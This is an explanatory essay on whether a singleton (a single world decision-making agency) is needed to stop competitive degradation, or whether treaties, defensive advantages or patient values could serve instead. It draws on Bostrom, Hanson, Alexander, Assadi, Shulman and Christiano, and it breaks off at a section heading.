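# Is a singleton needed to stop harmful competition, or could other forms of coordination do the same job?

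## What is a singleton, and when would an agreement amount to one?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in informal remarks in 2002 and defined it more fully in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). He wanted one word for every arrangement that could solve global coordination problems. The alternative is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers and no authority above them. Today's world is multipolar. States sign treaties and join international bodies, but no higher authority can compel a powerful state to keep its commitments.

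Bostrom and other writers on the long-term future have argued that independent powers may be unable to stop some kinds of harmful competition, and that a singleton could. Critics point to treaties, shared norms and other arrangements among equals as alternatives. How much the two sides disagree depends on what counts as a singleton, and Bostrom's definition covers much more than a world government.

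### Coordination problems

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. The simplest version has two parties with two choices each. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to compete, for example by building a new weapon, or to restrain themselves by not building it. The first number in each cell of the table is the value of the outcome to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

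| | B restrains | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A competes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by competing and 3 by holding back. If B competes, A gets 1 by competing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by competing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both compete and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state is malicious or badly informed.

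Exchanging promises does not change the payoffs, so if A expects B to keep its promise, A still does best by breaking its own. Defection means breaking or staying out of an arrangement while others keep to it. Where many parties share a benefit, such as clean air, defection often takes the form of free-riding, in which a party enjoys the benefit without contributing to it.

An enforcer can change these payoffs by fining any state that competes. Against a restrained rival, competing is then worth 5 minus the fine, which is less than the 3 from restraint if the fine exceeds 2. Against a competing rival, it is worth 1 minus the fine, which is less than the 0 from restraint if the fine exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice in both cases, and if both states see this, neither competes and no fine is imposed. An enforcer who catches only half of all violations must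 set the fine above 4 to get the same average effect. This is why arms control depends so much on verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

A singleton could impose such a fine, but anything else that lowers the value of defection by more than 2 would also work, including retaliation by the other party or the loss of future dealings.

### Competition that nobody decides on

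The states in the table choose knowingly, but competition can also transform a society over many generations without anyone facing such a choice. Competitive degradation is the loss of things people value because those who sacrifice them gain an advantage over those who do not. On one reading of prehistory, the spread of farming is an example.

According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond, who popularised this history, called the change the worst mistake humans ever made. Assadi objects that it was not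 a mistake, because nobody chose it and nobody could have coordinated a different outcome across the world with stone-age technology. In the payoff table, a band that kept foraging beside a growing farming population corresponds to the lone restrainer, with a payoff of 0.

There is good evidence that farmers displaced foragers in Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated individuals who moved, mated, competed for resources and sometimes learned to farm from their neighbours. They compared the results with ancient DNA from 618 early European farmers and with the speed at which farming advanced, about a kilometre a year. The simulations matched the record only if fewer than 0.1 per cent of farmers converted a forager each year. Farming spread through Europe mainly because farmers and their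 descendants moved into new areas. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, likewise trace the first stage of this spread to migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean, with more local mixing later. In Anatolia, however, LaPolice and colleagues note that foragers took up farming themselves.

Farmers displaced foragers slowly, and sometimes incompletely. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) models the two groups as populations competing for the same land. Each grows towards a limit set by the land and loses members at a rate proportional to the product of the two population sizes, so losses rise with contact. These losses include violence, disease and simple departure. When the researchers fitted the model to radiocarbon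 dates, foragers took on average about 340 years to disappear from eastern Iberia, 520 from the Japanese island of Kyushu and 735 from Denmark. In more than half of the Danish runs that fitted the data, some foragers remained at the end of the period. The researchers fitted only the outcome in which farmers survive in the long run. They found that competition between the groups, together with some assimilation, is enough to explain the record, though climate and other causes may also have contributed.

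Part of the process also has an alternative explanation. Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, note that early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging, which makes its success a puzzle. One answer they review is a ratchet, in which settled life allowed larger families and the population grew past what foraging could feed, so people could not go back to it. Dense farming populations later spread at the expense of sparser foraging ones. Only that last step involves competition between groups. A community alone on an island could have gone through the earlier steps, and a pact between farmers and foragers to respect each other's land would not have prevented them.

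It is less certain how much worse off the farmers were. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes would predict. Early farmers were shorter than expected, and the researchers suggest poorer nutrition, more disease or both as a partial cause. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a systematic review that found declining stature in 14 analyses from several continents, but also regions where stature held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) adds that in many regions foragers and farmers differed less in body size, diet and infection than older accounts assumed. *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience,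 not hardship* (2025) reports that diets around Lake Titicaca in the Andes stayed much the same for some four thousand years across the transition to farming. The idea of competitive degradation fits the European case well but is too simple as a general account of how farming began.

### Bostrom's definition

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can, among other things, prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Its domain extends as far as other agents can reach. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

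His list of possible singletons includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. It also includes a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced to the same level as that machine.

Other forms have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together be an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense, and would make up a singleton. A moral code could also become a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom also requires the code to be prescriptive enough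 to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

A singleton could contain many people and groups with aims of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom therefore calls the concept "much broader and more abstract" than that of a world government, meaning a state-like body with a worldwide monopoly on legitimate force.

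He lists four problems that a good singleton could solve and that a world of many independent powers perhaps could not:

- Arms races, which are costly even when they never lead to war and which could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough.
- A race to colonise space that would burn up resources which everyone might have shared. The economist Robin Hanson built a model that predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
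- Extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. The winner might then form a singleton of its own, but Bostrom thinks that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.
- Evolution towards outcomes that are terrible by present standards. A singleton could deliberately change which traits and ways of life succeed, an argument that Bostrom develops in a separate paper.

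The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it is more likely true than not, partly because human societies have tended to organise themselves on ever larger scales. He has reservations about the idea, however, and warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

### Where an agreement ends and a singleton begins

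Bostrom says that all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. This is a problem for anyone arguing that only a singleton can solve them. If a universal code with no ruler counts as a singleton, their claim comes close to saying that solving these problems takes effective global coordination, which hardly anyone would deny. Even someone who puts all their hope in treaties could agree, because a sufficiently successful set of treaties would be a singleton.

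Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the term, states the requirement even more loosely, asking only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. The entry does not specify how closely humanity must resemble one.

The claim has some content, because the two powers exclude some arrangements. A treaty that bans one class of weapon might permanently solve the problem of that weapon, but it would not control the major features of the world, and if its members were free to leave, it could not block threats to its own supremacy. So one can make the substantive claim that the worst coordination problems can be solved only by an arrangement that controls a great deal and that nobody can overthrow. The claim that only a world government can solve them is much stronger. Readers who meet the word "singleton" are likely to picture a world government, but an argument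 for the first claim supports the second only if it also shows that codes, alliances and converging values would fail.

Assadi avoids part of the confusion by treating world government and strong multilateral coordination as separate ways to stop competition from shaping the future. He bases his definition of world government on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state, as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory, and extends the territory to all of human civilisation. But he concedes that the boundary may be fuzzy. Weber held that others may use force only so far as the state permits, and Assadi finds it unclear whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many by that test.

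Bostrom's criteria do not settle the case either. The Confederation's Congress heard appeals in boundary disputes between the states, which gave it some authority over territory. But it could not levy taxes, and it depended on the states for money and troops. If the whole world formed a confederation on the same pattern, people would disagree about whether it was a world government or a far-reaching treaty.

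The boundary also shifts as institutions grow stronger. Assadi observes that global bodies today mostly rely on weak rewards and penalties, such as access to markets or aid. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are seeking nuclear weapons. Assadi says that if such bodies ever become able to enforce their decisions directly, they will have become a world government. This usage biases any comparison between agreements and world government, because an agreement that gained real powers of enforcement would count as a success for government instead. He still counts the worldwide campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success of coordination without a ruler.

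### Five features in place of a yes or no

Disputes over the label become easier to handle if one asks how much an arrangement has of each of five features.

An arrangement's coverage is the set of parties it binds. In the two-state table, a single outsider is enough to bring back the payoff of 5 against 0. With more parties, the coverage required depends on how many of them can do the harmful thing.

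Scope is the range of conduct that the arrangement can restrict. Rivals who agree to give up one weapon may put the money they save into another, so they can fully comply with a narrow rule and still compete in other ways.

Enforcement includes both detecting defection and responding to it. As in the payoff table, the test is whether a defector can expect to lose more than it gains.

Durability matters most where the harm builds up slowly. Assadi remarks that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. Even a very long pause in competition may only postpone the harm.

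Central decision-making means one agency can decide for everyone, including on matters nobody foresaw at the start. Without it, the parties must negotiate again over each new danger, and any of them may refuse.

The table sets three typical arrangements side by side.

| Feature | World state | Strong treaty | Voluntary pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everyone, willing or not | States that join, with some pressure on outsiders | Whoever signs |
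| Scope | Whatever conduct it chooses to regulate | Conduct named in the text | Often a single promise, loosely worded |
| Enforcement | Courts, police and armed force | Inspections, and penalties that members apply | Damage to reputation |
| Durability | Until collapse, revolt or secession | While the main members find it worth keeping | Until a signatory changes its mind |
| Central decision-making | Full | Slight; members negotiate most changes | None |

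Actual cases won't fit these columns neatly. A weak world state might enforce its laws less reliably than the members of a good treaty enforce their rules. A world state facing constant revolt would lack the first of Bostrom's two powers.

Bostrom's example of a universal moral code shows where definitions of a singleton can differ. The code could cover any subject, it would bind everyone, its followers would enforce it, and it might last indefinitely. But it would have no legislature, so if someone invented a weapon that the code did not mention, no agency could amend it. The followers would have to agree on a new rule themselves or go without one. Bostrom would still call the code a singleton as long as it produced coordinated behaviour, but someone who reserved the word for bodies that can make decisions would not.

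His four problems also differ in what they require in each row. An agreement that binds only two powers and restricts one kind of weapon might end an arms race between them, for as long as nobody else can build that weapon. A race to colonise space would require rules that bind everyone able to launch a ship, for as long as there is anything left to claim. An agreement to halt the spread of farming would have had to bind every community that could clear a field, and last for several thousand years.

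## Why think that only a singleton can stop competitive degradation?

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives the fullest argument that only a singleton can stop competitive degradation. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing good things because it has produced minds, language and civilisation. He objects partly that past success is weak evidence for this, since the inhabitants of planets where life survived would look back on a long run of success even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose. His main objection is that a trend towards greater complexity could continue while everything people value disappears.

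### Bostrom's two scenarios

Both scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, engineers learn to split minds into modules by ability and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can then buy time on a specialist module. Others buy language skills, and eventually hire modules to manage their lives. An upload that insists on doing everything itself loses ground to more efficient rivals. The process could end in a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings in it. Most people value companies and states only for what they do for conscious beings, and Bostrom argues that this economy would have no value because it would benefit nobody.

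He admits that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, in which case minds like ours would still have a role. But he sees no good reason to count on this, since the human design may be best only for biological brains.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on intense, repetitive labour. Humour, love, sport and art were useful to our ancestors, or at least came from traits that were. They may not still be useful when the competitors are uploads.

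Bostrom thinks today's comforts depend on unusual conditions. Few people try to have as many descendants as they can (hardly anyone donates to sperm or egg banks as often as possible), and human children take many years to mature. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, raising average incomes. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall towards subsistence unless something limited the copying. Settling space would not prevent this, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources much more slowly than exponential growth adds people.

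Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive just because they might serve as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to survive despite the burden, and human display may work in a similar way. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads may reproduce without sex. They might also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. And some signals that use up resources have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

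### Why he rejects prevention

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they retain consciousness and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. If rivals grow faster by giving these things up, the only remedies he sees are to prevent such rivals from arising or to change what society rewards so that eudaemonic agents can compete.

Prevention looks easiest where the danger comes from copying errors, because uploads could check every copy against the original before running it. But new behaviour also comes from learning, from enhancement, and from combining modules in new ways. A society might have to ban experiments and reforms to rule all of that out, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no practical and ethical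 way to remove them from the population. He keeps prevention as a supplementary measure against specific dangers, for example through a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

The remaining option is to change what society rewards. Outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done, so Bostrom prefers taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning it outright. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns. Efficient but mindless agents could still be useful. If robots owned property, for instance, eudaemonic agents might have a smaller fraction of the world's resources but a larger total amount.

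An economist might object that no subsidy is necessary, since people who value a eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Property rights may not hold. More productive agents might seize what others own or lobby for laws that favour them, and they could also be first to claim resources that nobody owns yet.
- Values may drift. If some eudaemonic agents change their preferences, or have offspring who do not share them, their numbers will shrink unless as many others change in the opposite direction.
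- The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want it to exist in the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so each free-rides.

### Why the remedy has to cover the whole world

Any country could try such taxes and subsidies at home, so up to this point Bostrom has given no reason for a singleton. His decisive step is to argue that selection would then reappear between countries. A country that pays to protect eudaemonic life is, by assumption, not producing as much as it can. Countries that put everything into output grow faster, and in the long run the protective country becomes marginal, disappears or gives up its policy. It may even give up early, because a government that expects to fall behind has a reason to cut its protections first.

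A singleton has no outside competitors, so nothing penalises it for producing less than it could. But Bostrom says it would still need to keep its own population from evolving in a way that overthrew its constitution, perhaps through separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. Distant space colonies would pose the same problem. He suggests that a singleton could send out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws, or delay settlement until it knew how to make such colonists.

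Bostrom describes how eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. In a general war over resources, alliances would probably include both efficient and eudaemonic agents. If advanced minds could verifiably commit to an alliance permanently, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on. But he points out that this coalition would in effect be a singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route.

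He does not claim that either scenario is likely. He says there is no strong reason to think either that competition leads to such outcomes by default or that it doesn't. Even if it does, and only a singleton could prevent them, he treats what to promote now as a separate question. A singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

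### How fast a small disadvantage adds up

Some simple arithmetic shows why Bostrom does not need the protective powers to be at a large disadvantage. Suppose that powers which protect costly values start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, and that their resources grow one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of their resources to those of their rivals after *t* years is

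9 × e^(−0.01*t*)

The two sides are equal after about 220 years, when e^(0.01*t*) reaches 9. The protective powers fall to 1 per cent of the total after about 680 years, when e^(0.01*t*) reaches 891.

| Yearly growth gap | Years until the two sides are equal | Years until the protective powers hold 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 2,200 | 6,800 |
| 1 percentage point | 220 | 680 |
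| 5 percentage points | 44 | 136 |

A bigger head start helps surprisingly little. Even if the protective powers started with 99 per cent of resources, a gap of one percentage point a year would end their majority after about 460 years. Uploads could go through the same process much faster. If the gap were one percentage point a week, the two sides would be equal in a little over four years.

The result depends on three assumptions, and a modest change to any of them can alter the outcome.

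This argument requires the growth gap to last. If the gap started at one percentage point and halved every century, the protective powers' share would never fall below about 68 per cent. Assadi notes that many practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage are widespread today. For example, many governments restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that countries' freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. If growth eventually runs into physical limits while populations keep rising, people may again have to struggle to survive, with little to spare for costly values. New technology also keeps changing which institutions do best, so selection has little time to favour any one of them. If technology stopped changing, selection would have much longer. However, an end to growth would also end the growth gap in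 the example. The protective powers would then lose their share only if rivals took their resources or if they gave up their own values.

For the protective share to keep falling, behaviour also has to be inherited faithfully. Suppose that each year 0.2 per cent of the rivals' resources passed to people who adopted the protective powers' values, perhaps because the grandchildren of ruthless founders preferred a comfortable life. The protective share would then stop falling at 20 per cent. If values drifted the other way, it would fall faster.

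Finally, there must be no safe refuge. The protective powers could grow richer even as their share of the total fell. If their wealth grew at 2 per cent a year and their rivals' at 3, they would be about 80 times richer when they lost their majority than at the start. They would be in danger only if their rivals could take what they had. Bostrom distinguishes between dying out and holding a shrinking share, but he considers both disastrous, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere, and less about how much of the universe they fill, has reason to find a secure minority share tolerable.

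### Hanson's race into space

Bostrom's worry about unclaimed resources draws on a formal model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998). In the model, colonists send small craft, which Hanson calls seeds, to stars and other sites with usable resources. Each successful seed starts a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty site, so the first to arrive gets it. The colonists have varied values and enough independence to act on them, and the process goes on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

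The central result comes from comparing *N*, the number of seeds a colony launches, with *A*, the number it must launch for one, on average, to survive the journey. A colony founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. If this ratio is above 1 at the front of the expansion, colonists there have a surplus, and some of their descendants can use it to move faster, either by launching earlier or by sending seeds farther. Those descendants pull ahead and become the new front. The front stabilizes only when nobody there has a surplus left, which happens when *N* equals *A*. A colony able to launch a million seeds will then launch them on journeys that only one in a million survives.

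Colonists who want to use their resources for anything besides expansion cannot stay at the front. Those who fall behind are mostly descendants of frontier colonists, and if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

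Competition in this model does not require anyone to attack anyone else. Even if a community defended its own star perfectly, others would still take everything beyond it, and a law that applied only at home would not slow the race.

The model does not prove that a singleton is the only remedy, because Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in empty sites. He listed coordination among colonies, drift in colonists' preferences and slower waves of settlers with different values as topics for later work. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He noted that in nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, while competition continues on larger scales.

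Selection at the front also needs many generations to work. *Space races* contrasts the short hops in Hanson's model with long-range settlement, which uses limited resources and involves few generations. That gives selection less opportunity to change the settlers, although competition within the settling civilisation might still push that civilisation towards a different strategy. Carl Shulman also asked, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), how much of an advantage colonists gain by giving up everything except expansion.

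### Multipolar traps

The best-known popular version of the argument is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which collects examples of what he calls multipolar traps. In each, competitive degradation begins when people competing for one thing get the chance to do better at it by sacrificing something else they value. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has gained on anyone else. Alexander takes the name Moloch, a Carthaginian demon, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for a system that keeps going although everyone in it hates the result.

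Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen scenarios in the essay. In one, fishermen would all benefit if everyone used filters, but the arrangement fails because they cannot punish those who refuse. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* sorts the examples into prisoner's dilemmas, such as overfishing, and races to the bottom, such as the Malthusian trap, in which a growing population consumes every gain in food.

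Most of these examples do not call for a singleton. The fishermen need an authority or an effective agreement that covers their own waters. They would need a larger one only if fish farmed elsewhere without filters drove them out of business. But Alexander also considers a society that uses authoritarian rule to prevent harmful competition within its borders, and he concludes that foreign societies without such restraints would probably outcompete it. Bostrom takes the same step from local to worldwide control. Alexander hopes for what he calls a Gardener, an entity that optimises the world for human values. If nobody could overthrow or escape it, the Gardener would be a singleton.

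Critics have questioned how ruthless the competitors would be. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, for example, argues that the pessimism largely disappears if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish.

### Assadi's three routes

Assadi accepts much of this reasoning but not the conclusion that a singleton is necessary. He identifies three conditions that could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

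A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run. In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives the example of a government that assigns property rights in space and taxes the owners, so that territory would no longer go to whoever gave up the most to get it. The government would have to be able to police space as well as the Earth.

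Strong multilateral coordination would let independent powers agree on such rules and enforce them on one another. This differs from Bostrom's view partly in vocabulary, since he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

Strong defensive advantage means that protecting what one has takes far fewer resources than taking it from others. It departs further from Bostrom because it requires no common decision. If five states could not successfully attack one another, each could largely ignore the others. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where foragers kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which could have the same effect.

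A defensive advantage helps people keep what they already hold, so it works better against conquest than against Hanson's race for unclaimed resources. The Andaman Islanders kept their islands, but farmers still took most of the world's good land.

None of the three guarantees success. A world government might choose badly or have no idea what its decisions would lead to in a million years. Assadi also cites Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem would return whenever a civilisation met one from another planet. Bostrom's singleton would face the same difficulty, since it would then have outside competitors.

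### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi argues that if all three conditions are absent, an evolutionary future is unavoidable. The probability of such a future then cannot be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities on the right are 70, 60 and 50 per cent. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. These figures assume that humanity survives and stays in control long enough for the question to arise. If there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first, Assadi's adjustment multiplies the bound by 0.8, which gives about 17 per cent.

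Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, and does not defend any particular estimate. If someone thinks the three conditions are equally likely, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, they must give each a chance of about 79 per cent to bring the bound below 1 per cent.

The second and third probabilities have to be conditional, because the routes affect one another. Assadi points out that Britain went from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent during the industrial revolution, and that a similar leap could take a country from 15 per cent today to 95 per cent and allow it to conquer the world. Strong defences would make such a conquest harder. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul make attacking it very dangerous. A world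 that never comes under one government is therefore more likely than average to have strong defences, and ignoring this would set the bound too high. Better lie detection, by contrast, might make both treaties and a voluntary world government easier to achieve. The failure of one would then be evidence that the other would fail too, so the bound would be too low if it left out that link.

The conditions also have to last. Under the formula, a world government that eventually broke up and wasn't replaced would have to count as absent.

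This is also not a lower bound on the chance of a bad future, because Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

The most important premise is that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Assadi confirmed in the interview with Hear This Idea that he holds this view. But the premise depends on much the same assumptions as the growth example. If values that take resources to uphold carried no lasting disadvantage, or if successful competitors regularly adopted them, the world might develop roughly as people wanted without any of the three conditions. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of this would have to multiply the original 21 per cent by 0.7, lowering the bound to about 15 per cent.

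## Could good values survive competition without any coordination?

Bostrom's case for a singleton assumes that people who spend resources on worthwhile lives fall behind people who do not. That is true if they spend during the competition, but if they can wait until it is over, they may lose almost nothing, and good values could survive without a ruler or an agreement. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012.

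### Compete first, spend later

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, which stop at a star, build more probes from local materials and launch them towards other stars. The Eudaimonians expand at close to full speed until their probes reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start producing welfare.

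This plan adds a little to each probe's load. Any probe needs software, star charts and a large technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create worthwhile lives at the end, or to obey later orders from home, might add one part in a billion to that. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and shielding, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make more difference.

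The argument depends on the expansion of the universe, which limits probes to galaxies within some billions of light years. The Eudaimonians' handicap is too small to matter over that distance. If probes could travel forever, the argument would fail. Over a trillion trillion light years, the same handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them.

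Shulman also answers Hanson's prediction that colonists at the front will burn nearly everything for speed. The Eudaimonians would burn resources too, whenever the extra speed gained them more than it used up. As the reachable universe filled, a faster probe would have fewer places left to claim, so they would burn less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems at all.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) extends the argument from space probes to natural selection in general. He argues that selection favours patience rather than selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself have the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend themselves in the meantime. Patient investors, however, earn higher returns and end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about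 the distant future may have more children or work to shape institutions that will outlast them.

Christiano gives two reasons why history looks less hopeful. Animals rarely plan for distant goals, so those that multiplied had an immediate drive to reproduce. Parents also cannot reliably pass on their values. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because the new staff it hires as it grows gradually pull it back towards the values of the population it recruits from. Machines might escape both limits if they could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values.

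### What waiting requires

A simple example shows how much depends on patience, stable values and secure holdings. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources and compete for unclaimed territory for a thousand years. A lineage that reinvests all its income grows by 2 per cent a year, and the expansionist lineage always does this. When the territory runs out, each lineage has to defend what it holds. Let *k* be the cost of defending against each unit of resources that an enemy spends on attack. If the expansionists put everything into attack, a lineage with a share *p* of all resources must spend *k*(1 − *p*) on defence. What it has left for its own values is

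*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

| What the other lineage does | Its share when the race ends | *k* | Left for its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything and keeps its values | 50% | 0.05 | 47.5% |
| Spends a tenth of its income on its values from the start | 12% | 0.05 | 7.5% |
| Reinvests everything, but 0.1% of its resources pass each year to heirs with expansionist values | 18% | 0.05 | 14% |
| Reinvests everything and keeps its values, but defence costs as much as attack | 50% | 1 | 0% |

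The lineage that spends a tenth of its income grows by 1.8 per cent a year instead of 2, and over a thousand years this difference makes it lose most of its share. It benefits from what it spends along the way, but that spending totals only about a ninth of what it holds at the end. The drifting lineage is as patient as the one in the first row and still loses more than half its share. If it lost 1 per cent a year to drift, it would finish with about 0.002 per cent of all resources, far too little to fund its own defence.

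Few people save for a thousand years, and Assadi is unsure whether anyone would give up present consumption for benefits so far off. It may be easier to program a probe to do this than to find a person who would.

Drift may also be easier to prevent in machines, which can check their copies for errors. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that a system that has drifted might be reset to an earlier state. If people stopped ageing, leaders could stay in office and avoid the change of values that comes with each new generation.

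However, a commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the first agents built to keep their values would be efficient enough to compete with other designs, even if they could survive as a singleton. In that case the patient strategy would need a singleton, which it was supposed to replace. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. He thought people would probably keep their values through the transition to machine intelligence, but put the chance below 90 per cent.

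### Patient egoists

Even if selection favours patient agents, those agents need not be altruistic. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) accepts that altruism might survive, since some altruists will compete as hard as anyone. But he expects it to remain a minority value, because corporations, states and other agents with less altruistic goals can also plan ahead.

He doubts that planning for the next million years gives much advantage over being shrewd about the near future. Corporations and rich people already have strong influence over governments, and he does not see how planning further ahead would help anyone displace them. If power comes to depend on advanced AI, wealthy egoists can invest in the companies that build it. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has as much reason to be patient as any altruist.

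Tomasik also suspects that much of today's kindness comes from emotions that competition could eliminate. Cooperation among the powerful should last because it benefits them, but concern for animals and others who can offer nothing in return might not. He is wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change, since people can often construct equally convincing ones for opposite conclusions. His starting guess is that the future balance of egoists and altruists will resemble the balance among today's elites.

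This is less of a disagreement than it seems, because Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. Selfish people might build good lives for themselves, but they have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that future generations are happy. A small minority of altruists could therefore be enough, if it can keep its resources. In the formula above, a lineage with 1 per cent of resources has something left only if defence takes less than about a hundredth of the resources that attack does. That is the worst case, in which all its rivals combine against it and use everything they have, whereas real rivals would also have to guard against one another.

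*Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, adds that people with good values might have disproportionate influence and still fail to make the future go well. It argues that too many unknown factors will interact for anyone to assign a precise probability to a good outcome.

### Rivals who want the race itself

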